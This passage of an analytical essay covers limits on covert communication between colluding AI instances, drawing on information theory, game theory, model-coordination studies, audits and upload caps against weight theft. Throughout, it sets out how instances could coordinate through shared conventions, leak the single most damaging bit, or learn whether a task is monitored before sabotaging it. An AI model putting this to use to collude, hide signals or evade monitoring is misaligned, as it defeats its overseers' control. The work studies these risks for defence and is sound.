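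Proofs of this kind could make it possible to check everything the model did instead of trusting the sender's account. But the model has to run in a whole-number version, which picked the same next token as the standard version 86.3 per cent of the time on a common text benchmark. Sable's proofs would also gradually reveal a company's secret weights, and Solberg estimates this would take about 20,000 proofs. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, keeps the weights hidden and works with a model of 400 billion parameters, but it doesn't check random sampling, the step that CLBC's public random numbers are meant to control.

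Proofs can also become a channel. A proof that hides its inputs normally contains random numbers chosen by whoever produced it, and it can be many megabytes long. The verifier should therefore check the proof and discard it, or store it where only auditors can read it, instead of passing it to the recipient.

### Random audits

Some operators can't publish their rules or the inner workings of their verifier, so outsiders can't check every message. For these cases Tailor proposes audits of randomly chosen records. If a fraction f of the accepted records is invalid and the auditor checks m of them independently, the chance of finding at least one invalid record is

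1 − (1 − f)^m

If 1 per cent of the records are invalid and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of missing every invalid record is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so the audit finds at least one about 95 per cent of the time. Three hundred checks work as well for 10 million records as for 10,000, provided that 1 per cent are invalid in both. If the auditor asked for a new proof of each selected record, 300 proofs at 27.53 seconds each would take about 2.3 hours.

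The operator must not know in advance which records the auditor will select, or it could prepare good evidence only for those. CLBC's chained hashes help, because the operator can commit to the whole transcript before the auditor draws the sample. But an audit happens after other instances have acted on the messages, and it tests only whether the records followed the rules. It can't detect information hidden in a permitted choice, and only the log₂ M limit restricts how much can be hidden that way.

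Audits are also much less likely to catch rare violations. If one record in 1,000 is invalid, an auditor who checks 300 records has only a 26 per cent chance of finding an invalid one, and would need to check about 3,000 to reach 95 per cent. A single invalid message among 100,000 has a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 300. If, as Schroeder de Witt argues, limiting the number of bits does not limit the harm they can cause, one message may be all that colluding instances need.

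## The view that a few bits can do as much harm as many

A cap on communication limits the number of bits, whatever they are about. Operators set caps to prevent harm, so they are assuming that a small leak does little damage. Schroeder de Witt disputes this assumption in the note on strategic confinement, accepting that a 1-bit channel can't carry more than 1 bit, whoever uses it, but arguing that we can learn little from this limit about the worst a sender can do with that bit.

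The argument begins with Lampson's customer, who can't work out what the bill should be, and so knows only the maximum amount of data it could leak. An ordinary program that leaks some of the customer's data through the bill won't necessarily leak the most damaging part. Schroeder de Witt replaces the program and its owner with *strategic* agents, which can reason about the effects of what they send and receive. A strategic sender can search the data for the most damaging fact and use the whole channel to send it.

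One bit is only a yes or a no, so the receiver also has to know which question it answers. The argument relies on *Schelling points*, choices that people expect one another to make without discussing them. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main clock. In the same way, two agents that know how lending works may both expect a bit from a loan file to indicate whether the borrower is likely to default. Because both agents already have this expectation, the channel has to carry only the answer.

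This may look like ordinary compression, with shared knowledge as the codebook. Schroeder de Witt partly agrees, since the theory of confinement has always allowed senders to use any code. The note adds that the sender chooses which information to keep based on the damage it will do.

### One damaging fact in a 1,000-bit record

Suppose that a record holds 1,000 unrelated yes/no facts, with both answers to each equally likely, and that disclosing all of it would cost the customer $1 million. One bit gets out, which is 0.1 per cent of the record. The expected cost depends on how the bit was chosen and on where the harm lies:

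| Who picks the bit | One fact causes all the harm | Every fact causes equal harm |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty program, at random | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| A strategic sender | $1 million | $1,000 |

An auditor who measured the leak in bits would get the same result in all four cases.

A damaging fact may be spread across many entries in a record. Whether a borrower will default, for example, may depend on hundreds of payments. A program that leaked one payment at random would reveal almost nothing about the risk of default, but a strategic sender can work out the answer from the whole file and send only that. In a team of AI instances, the fact might be whether the current task is a test planted by the operator.

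### When a small leak does mean small harm

Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which would justify the step from a small leak to small harm:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little knowledge for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
- The channel's remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Operators of AI teams can rarely assume that the sender is non-strategic. Developers train language models rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so nobody can fully certify how a model will act. Training also settles on one of many conventions that would have worked equally well, and Schroeder de Witt argues that an outsider generally can't predict which.

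Drexler recommends diversity partly to limit shared knowledge, but a team of copies has almost no diversity. Even between different models, diversity may provide only modest protection. If 16 facts were equally damaging and none stood out, the sender would need only 4 more bits to identify one, provided that both agents listed the facts in the same order.

The condition on capacity is hardest to meet when the harmful fact is rare. If one patient in 100 has a certain diagnosis, the entropy of that fact is only 0.08 bits per patient. A channel that carried 0.1 bits per patient could reliably reveal which patients on a long enough list have the diagnosis, because the sender can encode many answers together, as Shannon's result on noisy channels shows.

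The condition is also too lenient as worded. For a yes/no fact with equally likely answers, a capacity of 0.9 bits would satisfy it, but a receiver who learns 0.9 bits about such a fact can answer correctly up to 98.7 per cent of the time. With 0.1 bits the figure is up to 68 per cent, and with 0.01 bits about 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt sets the stricter requirement that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. Designers should use that version, although it is hard to meet with any useful channel.

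### Aumann's correlated signals

The idea that a tiny signal can change what a group achieves comes from game theory. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) showed that players can do better if each receives a private signal and the signals are related. Forges and Ray (2024) review that paper fifty years later in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* and go through one of its examples. One player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

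| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| Middle | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Both players would like to settle on 6 each, but then either could get 7 by switching. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The best equilibrium in this game gives each player about 4.67 on average.

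Now suppose a device draws A, B or C with equal probability. The row player learns only whether it drew A, and the column player learns only whether it drew C. The row player picks Bottom after an A and Top otherwise, while the column player picks Right after a C and Left otherwise. Draws A, B and C lead to payoffs of (7, 2), (6, 6) and (2, 7) respectively, so each player averages 5.

Neither player gains by ignoring the signal. A row player who hears "not A" knows that the column player is equally likely to pick Left or Right, so Top yields 4 on average and the best alternative yields 3.5. Game theorists call this a *correlated equilibrium*. Each signal carries about 0.92 bits, yet together they produce a result that no Nash equilibrium in this game can match. People tend to follow such signals. Forges and Ray report that the vast majority of subjects in laboratory experiments followed a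 mediator's recommendations.

Schroeder de Witt applies this idea to confinement, with the leaked bit selecting among the outcomes that colluding agents could bring about. Aumann's device supports only part of the argument, because it reveals no secret and raises each player's payoff by only about 7 per cent. The gain also depends on the game. According to Forges and Ray, related signals can't help both players in a two-player game where one's gain is the other's loss, and they add nothing in a standard model of competing firms with linear demand. These results give some support to Drexler's preference for systems with opposed aims, although Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could instil aims so precisely.

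### Scoring a leak by its value to the attacker

Computer security researchers noticed decades ago that a channel's capacity can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, described a noiseless channel whose first bit takes 1 unit of time to send, the second 2 units, the third 4, and so on. Its capacity is zero because the average rate falls towards zero as the message gets longer, but it can still send a 4-bit message without error in 15 units of time.

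Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how long a covert message the operator can tolerate, how quickly it may arrive and how accurate it may be. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* makes a related distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak would compromise and systems that fail only if information leaks fast enough.

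The field of *quantitative information flow*, which measures how much programs reveal about their secrets, went further by scoring leaks by how useful they are to an attacker. Entropy alone can be misleading. Suppose that a user's password is "password" half the time and otherwise one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely strings. Its entropy is about 501 bits, but an attacker with a single guess succeeds half the time.

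Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the analyst specify what the attacker wants. A *gain function* g(w, x) states how much the attacker gains from guess w when the secret is really x. Before any leak, the most that an attacker can expect is

V = max over w of Σ p(x) g(w, x)

where p(x) is the probability of each possible secret. After the leak, the analyst works out the attacker's best expected gain for each message that could have arrived, and averages over the messages.

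Suppose the leaked bit in the 1,000-bit record is the one damaging fact. An attacker who gains 1 for getting that fact right has an expected gain of 0.5 from guessing, and 1 after the leak. For an attacker who gains 1 only for getting the whole record right, the expected gain rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹. The leak doubles both expected gains, but it adds 0.5 to the first and practically nothing to the second.

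Standard leakage measures of this kind use the ratio of the attacker's prospects before and after the leak, so they give 1 bit for both attackers. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argue in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that the difference between the two prospects is sometimes more informative than the ratio. In their example, a program reveals one password, chosen at random, from a set of 1,000 passwords of 10 bits each. Measured by the ratio, the leak is 10 bits whether the attacker wants all the passwords or any one of them. But the chance of guessing all of them rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible, while the chance of guessing one rises from about 0.1 per cent to certainty.

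This research also limits the strategic confinement argument. Alvim and colleagues proved in 2012 that a channel's capacity bounds how much its messages can multiply an attacker's expected gain. A noiseless channel of k bits can multiply it by at most 2ᵏ, whatever the attacker wants, as long as no gain is negative. An attacker without the message could pick one of the 2ᵏ possible messages at random and act on it. The pick would be right with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the attacker could already expect at least that fraction of what the real message would bring.

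One bit can at most double a colluder's chance of success. If a harmful act requires a random 30-bit code, a 1-bit leak raises the chance of guessing the code from about one in a billion to two in a billion. One bit enables great harm only when the colluder was already close to being able to cause it, for example when it lacked only a yes/no fact that it could guess correctly half the time.

The limit on the ratio fails if a wrong guess can lead to a loss. Suppose that an agent gains 1 by sabotaging a task that nobody is monitoring and loses 10 if somebody is, and that both cases are equally likely. Sabotage would lose it 4.5 on average, so the agent does nothing and gains 0. If it learns from 1 bit whether the task is monitored, it can sabotage only when nobody is monitoring, and its average gain becomes 0.5. Operators who rely on the fear of detection should therefore worry most about leaks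 that reveal when detection is unlikely.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that research on quantitative information flow had already separated leakage from harm, but argues that the note differs because analysts normally fix the attacker's aims in advance, whereas strategic agents choose for themselves which fact to leak. The difference is smaller than this suggests. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) defines a measure that takes the worst case over everything an attacker might want to guess about the secret, which already covers a sender who picks the most useful fact. The note's more distinctive contribution is to connect the distinction between leakage and harm to Lampson's problem and to warn designers against treating a bound on leakage as a bound on harm.

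### Where ordinary limits still work

The strategic confinement argument is conceptual, and Schroeder de Witt reports no experiment. The note cites other studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without communicating, which makes shared Schelling points plausible. But agreeing on a convention in a coordination game is easier than searching a confidential file for its most damaging fact and trusting another agent to interpret one bit correctly. A direct test would give a sender a 1-bit channel and records whose disclosure would do a known amount of harm, then compare the harm from the sender's bit with the harm from a randomly chosen bit.

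Schroeder de Witt also accepts that ordinary limits work when harm is spread across many bits. One example is the theft of model weights, which Rinberg and colleagues studied. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, and a thief needs most of them. A budget of 100 bits would release about one part in 80 billion, which is too little to produce a working copy however those bits were chosen. The same is true of a large customer database or a product's source code, unless some short part of it, such as a password, is valuable on its own.

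When leaking a single fact would cause the harm, a designer can withhold that fact from the sender. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) states this as a formal property. Each agent has a role that determines which slice of the data it sees. If two versions of the data give the agent the same slice, and its other recorded inputs are the same, it must produce the same output for both. For example, an agent that books appointments and can't see diagnoses must produce the same output for two patient files that differ only in the diagnosis. Even an unlimited channel from that agent would therefore reveal nothing about the diagnosis.

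The proof follows immediately from how the framework defines an agent, so a real system has the property only if its software gives the agent no other route to the data. The designer also has to choose carefully which slice of the data the agent sees. If the agent can see a prescription for insulin, it can infer diabetes without seeing the diagnosis. And some agents need the damaging fact to do their jobs. For example, an agent that assesses loans has to judge whether borrowers will default.

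A designer can also limit what the receiver is able to do. In the same framework, an agent's turn proposes an action without changing the system's state. A later step carries the action out, and a designer can put checks there. Suppose a payments agent can spend at most $500 a day without a person's approval. If a colluding instance told it that nobody would review today's payments, it could still misspend no more than $500 that day, however many bits it received.

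This second approach fits the note's conclusion that designers may need to bound harm even where they can't guarantee confinement. It doesn't help when disclosure itself is the harm, as when an employer learns of an employee's illness, because the receiver need not act inside the system. Schroeder de Witt also suggests shaping agents' incentives and common knowledge, but admits that it is far from clear how anyone could control common knowledge. Drexler's advice to leave facts about the situation out of training is one attempt to do so.

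### Whether capability favours the colluders

Schroeder de Witt argues that strategic confinement gets harder as AI systems become more capable, even if they are not misaligned. Planning, using tools and predicting what others will think make agents commercially useful, but also make them better at finding channels and agreeing on what to send through them.

Overseers get more capable too, but Schroeder de Witt argues that the two sides do not benefit equally. Overseers mainly get better at interpreting messages, probing for hidden channels and reducing channel capacity. Colluding agents can obscure their messages, and can prove their identities to one another so that an overseer can't pose as an accomplice. They can also use the remaining capacity to send the most harmful fact. The overseer's improvements therefore mainly reduce the flow of information, which need not reduce harm, while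 the agents get better at doing harm with little information.

This reply assumes that overseers would use their new abilities only to strengthen their existing defences. A capable overseer could instead search the data for damaging facts before any agent sees them, or work out which actions a receiver should not be able to take. It could also predict what the agents would treat as a Schelling point, since it may know everything they know. The note's claim that outsiders can't predict learned conventions concerns an observer who is "unable to resimulate" the learning process. But a developer holds the model's weights and can run copies of the agents thousands of times to see how they interpret a given bit.

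The overseer still has a harder task in one respect, because it has to find every damaging fact, while the colluders need only one that it missed. Agents might also behave differently in the developer's trial runs if they realised they were being tested.

The channel also limits how much a sender gains from being more capable. With 1 bit, the sender's best option is to pass on the most harmful yes/no fact, and once it can reliably choose that fact, more intelligence doesn't help. A more capable receiver may do more damage with the same fact, so harm could keep rising, but only as far as the receiver's permissions allow, and the designer controls those.

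Schroeder de Witt cites mixed evidence. Some of it suggests that monitoring substantially improves security, although agents can reduce this benefit by adapting to the monitor. Schroeder de Witt also concedes that known methods of hidden signalling are not generally guaranteed to work against a monitor that alters messages in transit, but adds that agents could resend whatever the monitor corrupted and that rewording messages makes agents less useful. Under a fixed budget, though, every repeat would use up some of the agents' remaining bits.

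None of this shows which side gains more from rising capability, because the note doesn't measure either side's gains. Researchers could test the claim by making the agents and the overseer more capable together, holding the information budget fixed, and recording whether the damage rises or falls. The overseer should be able to withhold facts and restrict actions as well as read messages, because the claimed asymmetry depends on the overseer doing little besides monitoring and reducing capacity.

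## How tight a limit must be to prevent coordination

Colluding instances only need to send each other what they don't already share. Suppose one instance has a private reason to choose one of N joint plans, and the others consider every plan equally likely. Identifying the plan takes log₂ N bits, which is 10 bits for 1,024 plans and about 20 for a million. If the instances already agree on a plan and only need to know whether to go ahead, 1 bit is enough. If a convention learned in training settles both the plan and when to act, they don't need to send any bits.

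A budget smaller than log₂ N bits still helps the colluders, where N is the number of possible plans. Each bit can double their chance of success, so k bits let them pick the right plan with probability 2ᵏ/N. With 1,024 plans, five bits give them a 1 in 32 chance. To hold that chance to about 1 in 1,000, the operator would have to cut the budget to zero. With a million plans, a 10-bit limit would be enough.

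A start signal is limited to 1 bit only if its timing is fixed. Suppose a field reads "not yet" or "now" on each of 1,000 turns. Even if the sender uses the field only to start a plan, it can do so on any turn or never. These 1,001 possibilities let it convey up to about 10 bits.

### The theory of acting together

In *Coordination Capacity*, Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009) studied which patterns of joint behaviour a network can produce when its links carry a limited number of bits. They found that members that cannot communicate can still produce any pattern if they agreed on a scheme beforehand and can all see the same random numbers, such as a time stamp. For example, a worker could sabotage files at irregular moments and a reviewer could be lenient at exactly those moments.

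Members need messages when outside events determine one member's action, X, and another member's action, Y, has to be related to it. The link must then carry at least I(X;Y) bits per action, the mutual information between X and Y, so with no link Y can't depend on X.

Cuff and colleagues illustrate this with two workers and a list of tasks. The first worker receives a task at random, and the second must choose a different one. If there are ten tasks, the first worker's task has an entropy of log₂ 10 bits. Someone who sees only the second worker's choice can rule out one task, which leaves log₂ 9 bits. The link between the workers therefore has to carry the difference, log₂ 10 − log₂ 9, or about 0.15 bits per assignment. If the second worker had to choose the same task, the link would have to carry the full 3.3 bits.

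| Number of tasks | Bits to choose a different task | Bits to choose the same task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 6.64 |

The fractions are averages over many assignments, and the first worker has to see the whole run before it sends anything. Suppose there are 100 assignments of ten tasks each, and both workers hold the same long list of random sequences of 100 tasks. The probability that a random sequence differs from the first worker's at every step is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The first worker can expect to find such a sequence among the first few tens of thousands, and sending its position on the list takes about 15 bits. Using a list long enough to make finding one nearly certain adds two or three bits. Sending all 100 tasks would take 332 bits.

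Colluders need very little communication to avoid one another's targets, but much more to act on the same target. Memory resets make it harder to keep communication that low. If the first worker sees only one assignment and then forgets it, it has to send a separate yes or no for each assignment, for example to indicate whether it has the task that the second worker would otherwise take.

An operator also has to add up the limits on different links. In another example, three members each choose 0 or 1, events decide the first member's choice, and the three choices must always add up to an even number. The first member's links to the other two must carry 1 bit in total, but half a bit on each is enough. An auditor who compared any two members would find no relationship between their choices, because the pattern appears only in all three together.

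A member that receives no messages can still match another member's actions if both follow a sequence they fixed in advance. Cuff and colleagues proved that shared random numbers aren't needed to produce the right pattern on average. Withholding a shared clock, as Drexler recommends, therefore won't stop instances that already share a convention. Withholding the clock may make them easier to detect, because shared randomness helps when their joint behaviour has to look random under statistical tests. By this reasoning, the public random numbers in Tailor's protocol could help instances hide their coordination, since every instance can see them.

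Each message may also have a disadvantage for colluders, such as the risk of detection. In *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman (2006) analysed a repeated game in which one player knows more than the other about a changing situation. That player can share some or all of its knowledge, subject to a penalty or a cap. The paper gives what the players can earn in equilibrium and compares it with what they could earn without the penalty or cap. A comparison of this kind would be more useful to an operator than a count of bits, because it shows how much a limit reduces the gains from collusion.

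### What models agree on without messages

The theory assumes that the members have already agreed on a scheme. Instances of a language model have had no chance to agree on one, but they may have learned the same habits. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models coordinate tacitly, which means making matching choices without exchanging any message.

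The study used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. The three versions of the instructions were to pick an option, guess what a partner would pick, or try to choose the same option as a partner. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The study covered more than 20 models, and its main analysis used seven open ones from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families.

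The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5.

| Questions and instruction | Humans | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
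| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People who picked an option without trying to coordinate agreed little more often than chance. Llama models that picked the same way agreed slightly more often than people who were trying to coordinate. A team of copies can therefore make matching choices even when none of them intends to.

The score can also be used to calculate how many bits a convention saves. With five options and no convention, a sender would need 2.3 bits to guarantee a match. A score of 2.5 means that half of all pairs match, compared with a fifth by chance, so by the 2ᵏ/N rule the convention saves about 1.3 bits.

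More varied groups of models agreed less. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions in the "guess" and "coordinate" versions. The study is inconsistent about whether people also beat groups from a single model family on those questions. According to its text they did, but most of the averages above suggest they didn't. It does find that using one family substantially improves agreement. Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with human ones lowered the human score by 0.54 on the Amsterdam coordination questions and by 0.87 on the Nottingham ones. These results support Drexler's case for diversity and suggest that an operator who uses one model throughout needs a tighter limit.

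An operator can disrupt some of the models' conventions by shuffling the options separately for each instance. For example, when asked to choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, the models tended to choose whichever option came first, while people who were trying to match mostly chose Florida. But when the prompt recommended an option entirely different from the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and they scored 4.96 out of 5 in the "pick" version. Shuffling doesn't disrupt this kind of convention, because it is based on what the options mean.

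The prompts in this study were the same for every run, and they strongly affected agreement. On the question about days and times, telling the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham raised their score to 4.74 in the "coordinate" version. An operator's standing instructions can have a similar effect, because they reach every instance and may make one option stand out, without using any of the information budget.

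An overseer can't rely on human intuition to predict which option models will choose. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. This is another reason to look for such habits by running copies of the model.

Aharon and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two GPT-oss models and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes worsened it. The larger model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. This counts against the idea that colluders will coordinate better by thinking longer, although larger models did better in a second game.

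In that game, two players divide disks on a board without communicating. If they agree on who should get a disk, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Five disks can be divided in 32 ways without conflict, so agreeing on one by message would take 5 bits, but players who both follow a rule such as giving each disk to the nearer player need no message. When Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B's choices with choices recorded from people, the two sides earned about 61 in total, compared with 51 for two people. With the standard prompt, the human side averaged 32.0 when paired with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 when paired with the smaller GPT-oss-20B. Tacit coordination can therefore work even when the players' interests partly conflict.

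All these tasks had a short list of options and harmless outcomes, so they don't show how well colluding instances could settle on the same harmful plan when the options are open-ended.

### Conventions that form during the work

Models can also develop conventions by watching one another. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its last five encounters, including what its partners had chosen, but its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

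The whole group settled on one letter by round 15 with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more slowly with Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Schroeder de Witt cites this study and the one by Aharon and colleagues as support for shared Schelling points, but the agents in the naming game did exchange information. Each encounter revealed one letter out of ten, or up to 3.3 bits, and a group-wide convention formed even though each agent's memory held at most about 17 bits about its partners' choices.

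Resetting the agents' memory after every encounter should stop this process, because they would have nothing to learn from. But it wouldn't remove preferences that come from training. When agents with empty memories could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A.

Testing instances one at a time may not reveal which convention a group will adopt. With the ten-letter list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no statistically significant preference on their first move, yet their groups still settled on some letters more often than others. A small minority can sometimes overturn a group's convention by always using a different letter. This took 67 per cent of the group in one case with Llama 2 but only 2 per cent in one case with Llama 3, which is one agent in a group of 48, so an operator can't assume that one persistent colluder is too few to matter.

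### Small leaks that add up

A yes/no fact takes only 1 bit to send, so an operator who wants to protect one has to allow far less than that. Suppose both answers are equally likely, and the operator will accept a receiver guessing correctly 51 per cent of the time. The leak then has to stay below

1 − H(0.51) ≈ 0.0003 bits

where H(0.51) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities of 51 and 49 per cent.

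This limit is too loose if it applies to each message separately, even though it seems very strict. Suppose a receiver gets 1,000 messages, each with a hint that is right 51 per cent of the time, and goes with the majority. If the errors are unrelated, 510 hints will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the majority will be right about 74 per cent of the time.

| Independent hints | Sum of the leaks (bits) | Chance of a correct guess |
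|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 51% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 98% |

The sum in the last row exceeds 1 bit because the hints increasingly repeat what the receiver already knows. If all the hints had identical errors, the extra hints would add nothing and the receiver would stay at 51 per cent. An operator can't count on identical errors, because a colluding sender benefits from making them independent.

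To keep the receiver's final guess to at most 51 per cent accuracy after 1,000 messages, the operator would have to limit each message to about 0.0000003 bits. A single message could then raise the accuracy only from 50 to about 50.03 per cent. By Tailor's rule of thumb, detecting an effect that small would take around 30 million trials, so the operator would have to prove the limit from the channel's design instead of measuring it.

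Whether 74 per cent is dangerous depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. The saboteur in the earlier example gains 1 by acting when nobody is monitoring the task and loses 10 by acting when somebody is, so it should act only if it is at least 91 per cent sure that nobody is watching. It would be that sure in only about 12 per cent of unmonitored cases after 1,000 hints, but in 92 per cent after 10,000. Heavy penalties therefore let an operator tolerate a larger leak, but only up to a point.

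### Thresholds for ordinary computers

In 1985, the US Defense Department published thresholds for covert channels in its criteria for secure computer systems. It considered a channel of more than 100 bits per second too fast for a system to be called secure, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings, since closing every slow channel could make a system much less useful. It also called for systems to be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel faster than 0.1 bits per second.

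In guidance from 1993, the department acknowledged that no specific policy justified these figures, and that the right limit depends on what the system protects. One example was an archive of 10,000 satellite images, each of about 2 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take about 200 seconds to leak one image, and more than an hour to leak 0.2 per cent of the archive. The department considered this threat negligible, partly because auditors would probably notice a channel being used for that long. In the other example, a system generated 64-bit encryption keys that stayed valid for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so the department suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

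The next table applies these limits to colluding instances.

| Limit (bits per second) | Signal to start (1 bit) | One of 1,024 plans (10 bits) | 64-bit key | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 250,000 years |
| 0.1 | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 11 minutes | 2.5 million years |
| 0.002 | 8 minutes | 83 minutes | 9 hours | 127 million years |

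Even the strictest of these limits would let instances choose a plan and start it within an hour and a half. That limit would allow about 200 bits over the 28.7 hours of Anthropic's Fermat run. Rate limits are a poor defence against a plan to sabotage a project, because such a plan may stay useful for weeks.

In another of Moskowitz and Kang's examples, a channel sends 100 bits perfectly in its first unit of time and then produces only noise. Its capacity is zero, but it could still pass a short message, such as a whole 64-bit key, before the noise began.

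Moskowitz and Kang also argued that designers can't eliminate covert channels from many practical systems, because reliability requires some of the same signals that leak information. In their payroll example, a confidential program reads the hours an employee has worked, and a less confidential program then resets them. The second program needs confirmation that the first has finished, or it might reset the hours before anyone has calculated the pay. But the first program can leak information by varying how long it takes to confirm. Teams of AI instances depend on similar signals, such as whether a task is finished, so a limit of zero would often stop them from working together.

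### A secret too large to leak slowly

A much looser limit can prevent the theft of a large AI model's weights, because a thief needs most of a very large file. In 2024, an AI safety researcher proposed such a limit as a defence against attackers who have taken over the servers that run a model. The company would cap the total data leaving its data centre, allowing enough for customers' answers but too little for the weights to get out in a reasonable time. The cap would be relatively simple to enforce, since nobody would need to recognise the stolen data.

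The cap can be tighter if the answers take up less space. The researcher suggested placing a weaker model, which the company could accept losing, outside the secure servers to predict the stronger model's text. The servers would then send only the information needed to correct its predictions. In a small experiment, this reduced answers to less than 1 bit per token. The researcher thought that reaching 0.1 bits per token would require further measures, such as training the stronger model to write more predictably.

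Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and its servers produce 100 billion tokens of answers a day. If the company sets the cap at exactly what those answers need, the time to steal the model is:

| Bits per token | Daily cap | Theft using the whole cap | Theft using 1% of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 gigabytes | 5 days | 500 days |
| 1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 80 days | 22 years |
| 0.1 | 1.25 gigabytes | 800 days | 219 years |

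The last column is often more realistic. A thief who used the whole cap would leave customers with no answers, and using a large share would probably make the answers noticeably worse. Checks that rerun the model's answers, like those of Rinberg and colleagues, reduce the thief's share further.

These times are shorter if the company serves more customers or the model is smaller. With a trillion tokens a day, each would be a tenth as long. A thief might also shorten them by compressing the weights before sending them. The researcher initially saw about a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to resort to physical theft, and a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful defence even without such a guarantee. The researcher later became somewhat less optimistic because companies had begun to favour smaller models that do more reasoning per answer. That reasoning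 usually doesn't have to leave the data centre, which partly offsets the effect of this shift.

Anthropic adopted early limits of this kind in May 2025, when it strengthened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. They restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights.

Upload limits do almost nothing to stop instances from coordinating. The tightest cap in the table still allows 10 billion bits a day, enough to choose among 1,024 plans a billion times. Attackers who controlled the servers could also run the model there without taking a copy.

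### What a positive limit can block

Suppose an operator limits colluding instances to 10 bits in total, with no errors, for a whole project. The effect depends on how much the colluders need to learn from one another:

| What the colluders need | Bits required | Effect of a 10-bit budget |
|---|---|---|
| To follow a convention they already share | 0 | None |
| A signal to start, or a yes/no fact | 1 | None |
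| One plan out of 1,024 | 10 | None |
| One plan out of a million | 20 | They succeed about 1 time in 1,000 |
| To match 100 random choices among ten tasks | 332 | They match about three and must guess the rest |
| A one-terabyte model | 8 trillion | Blocks the theft |

An operator who wants to block a start signal has to allow less than 1 bit, which in practice means making the signal unreliable. This works best against plans that need many participants. With 0.1 bits, a single instance can judge correctly whether to start up to 68 per cent of the time. If ten instances must all judge correctly and their errors are independent, they succeed about 2 per cent of the time. If they all read the same noisy signal, they are right or wrong together and can again succeed up to 68 per cent of the time. The protection therefore depends on adding noise separately for each recipient, and on the plan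 failing if any of them misses the signal.

Operators can also increase how much information colluders need by planting more tests. Suppose a fraction f of the files in a project are tests that would expose sabotage, and one instance knows which. By the same reasoning as in the task example, helping another instance avoid the tests takes an average of log₂ (1/(1 − f)) bits per file sabotaged. If one file in ten is a test, that is 0.15 bits, so a 100-bit limit would allow about 650 acts of sabotage. If nine in ten are tests, it is 3.3 bits, and the limit would allow about 30. Planting so many tests would take a lot of work, and 30 acts of sabotage could still do serious damage. If the instances can recognise the tests themselves, they don't need messages to avoid them.

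## Whether a limit can be verified in a working agent system

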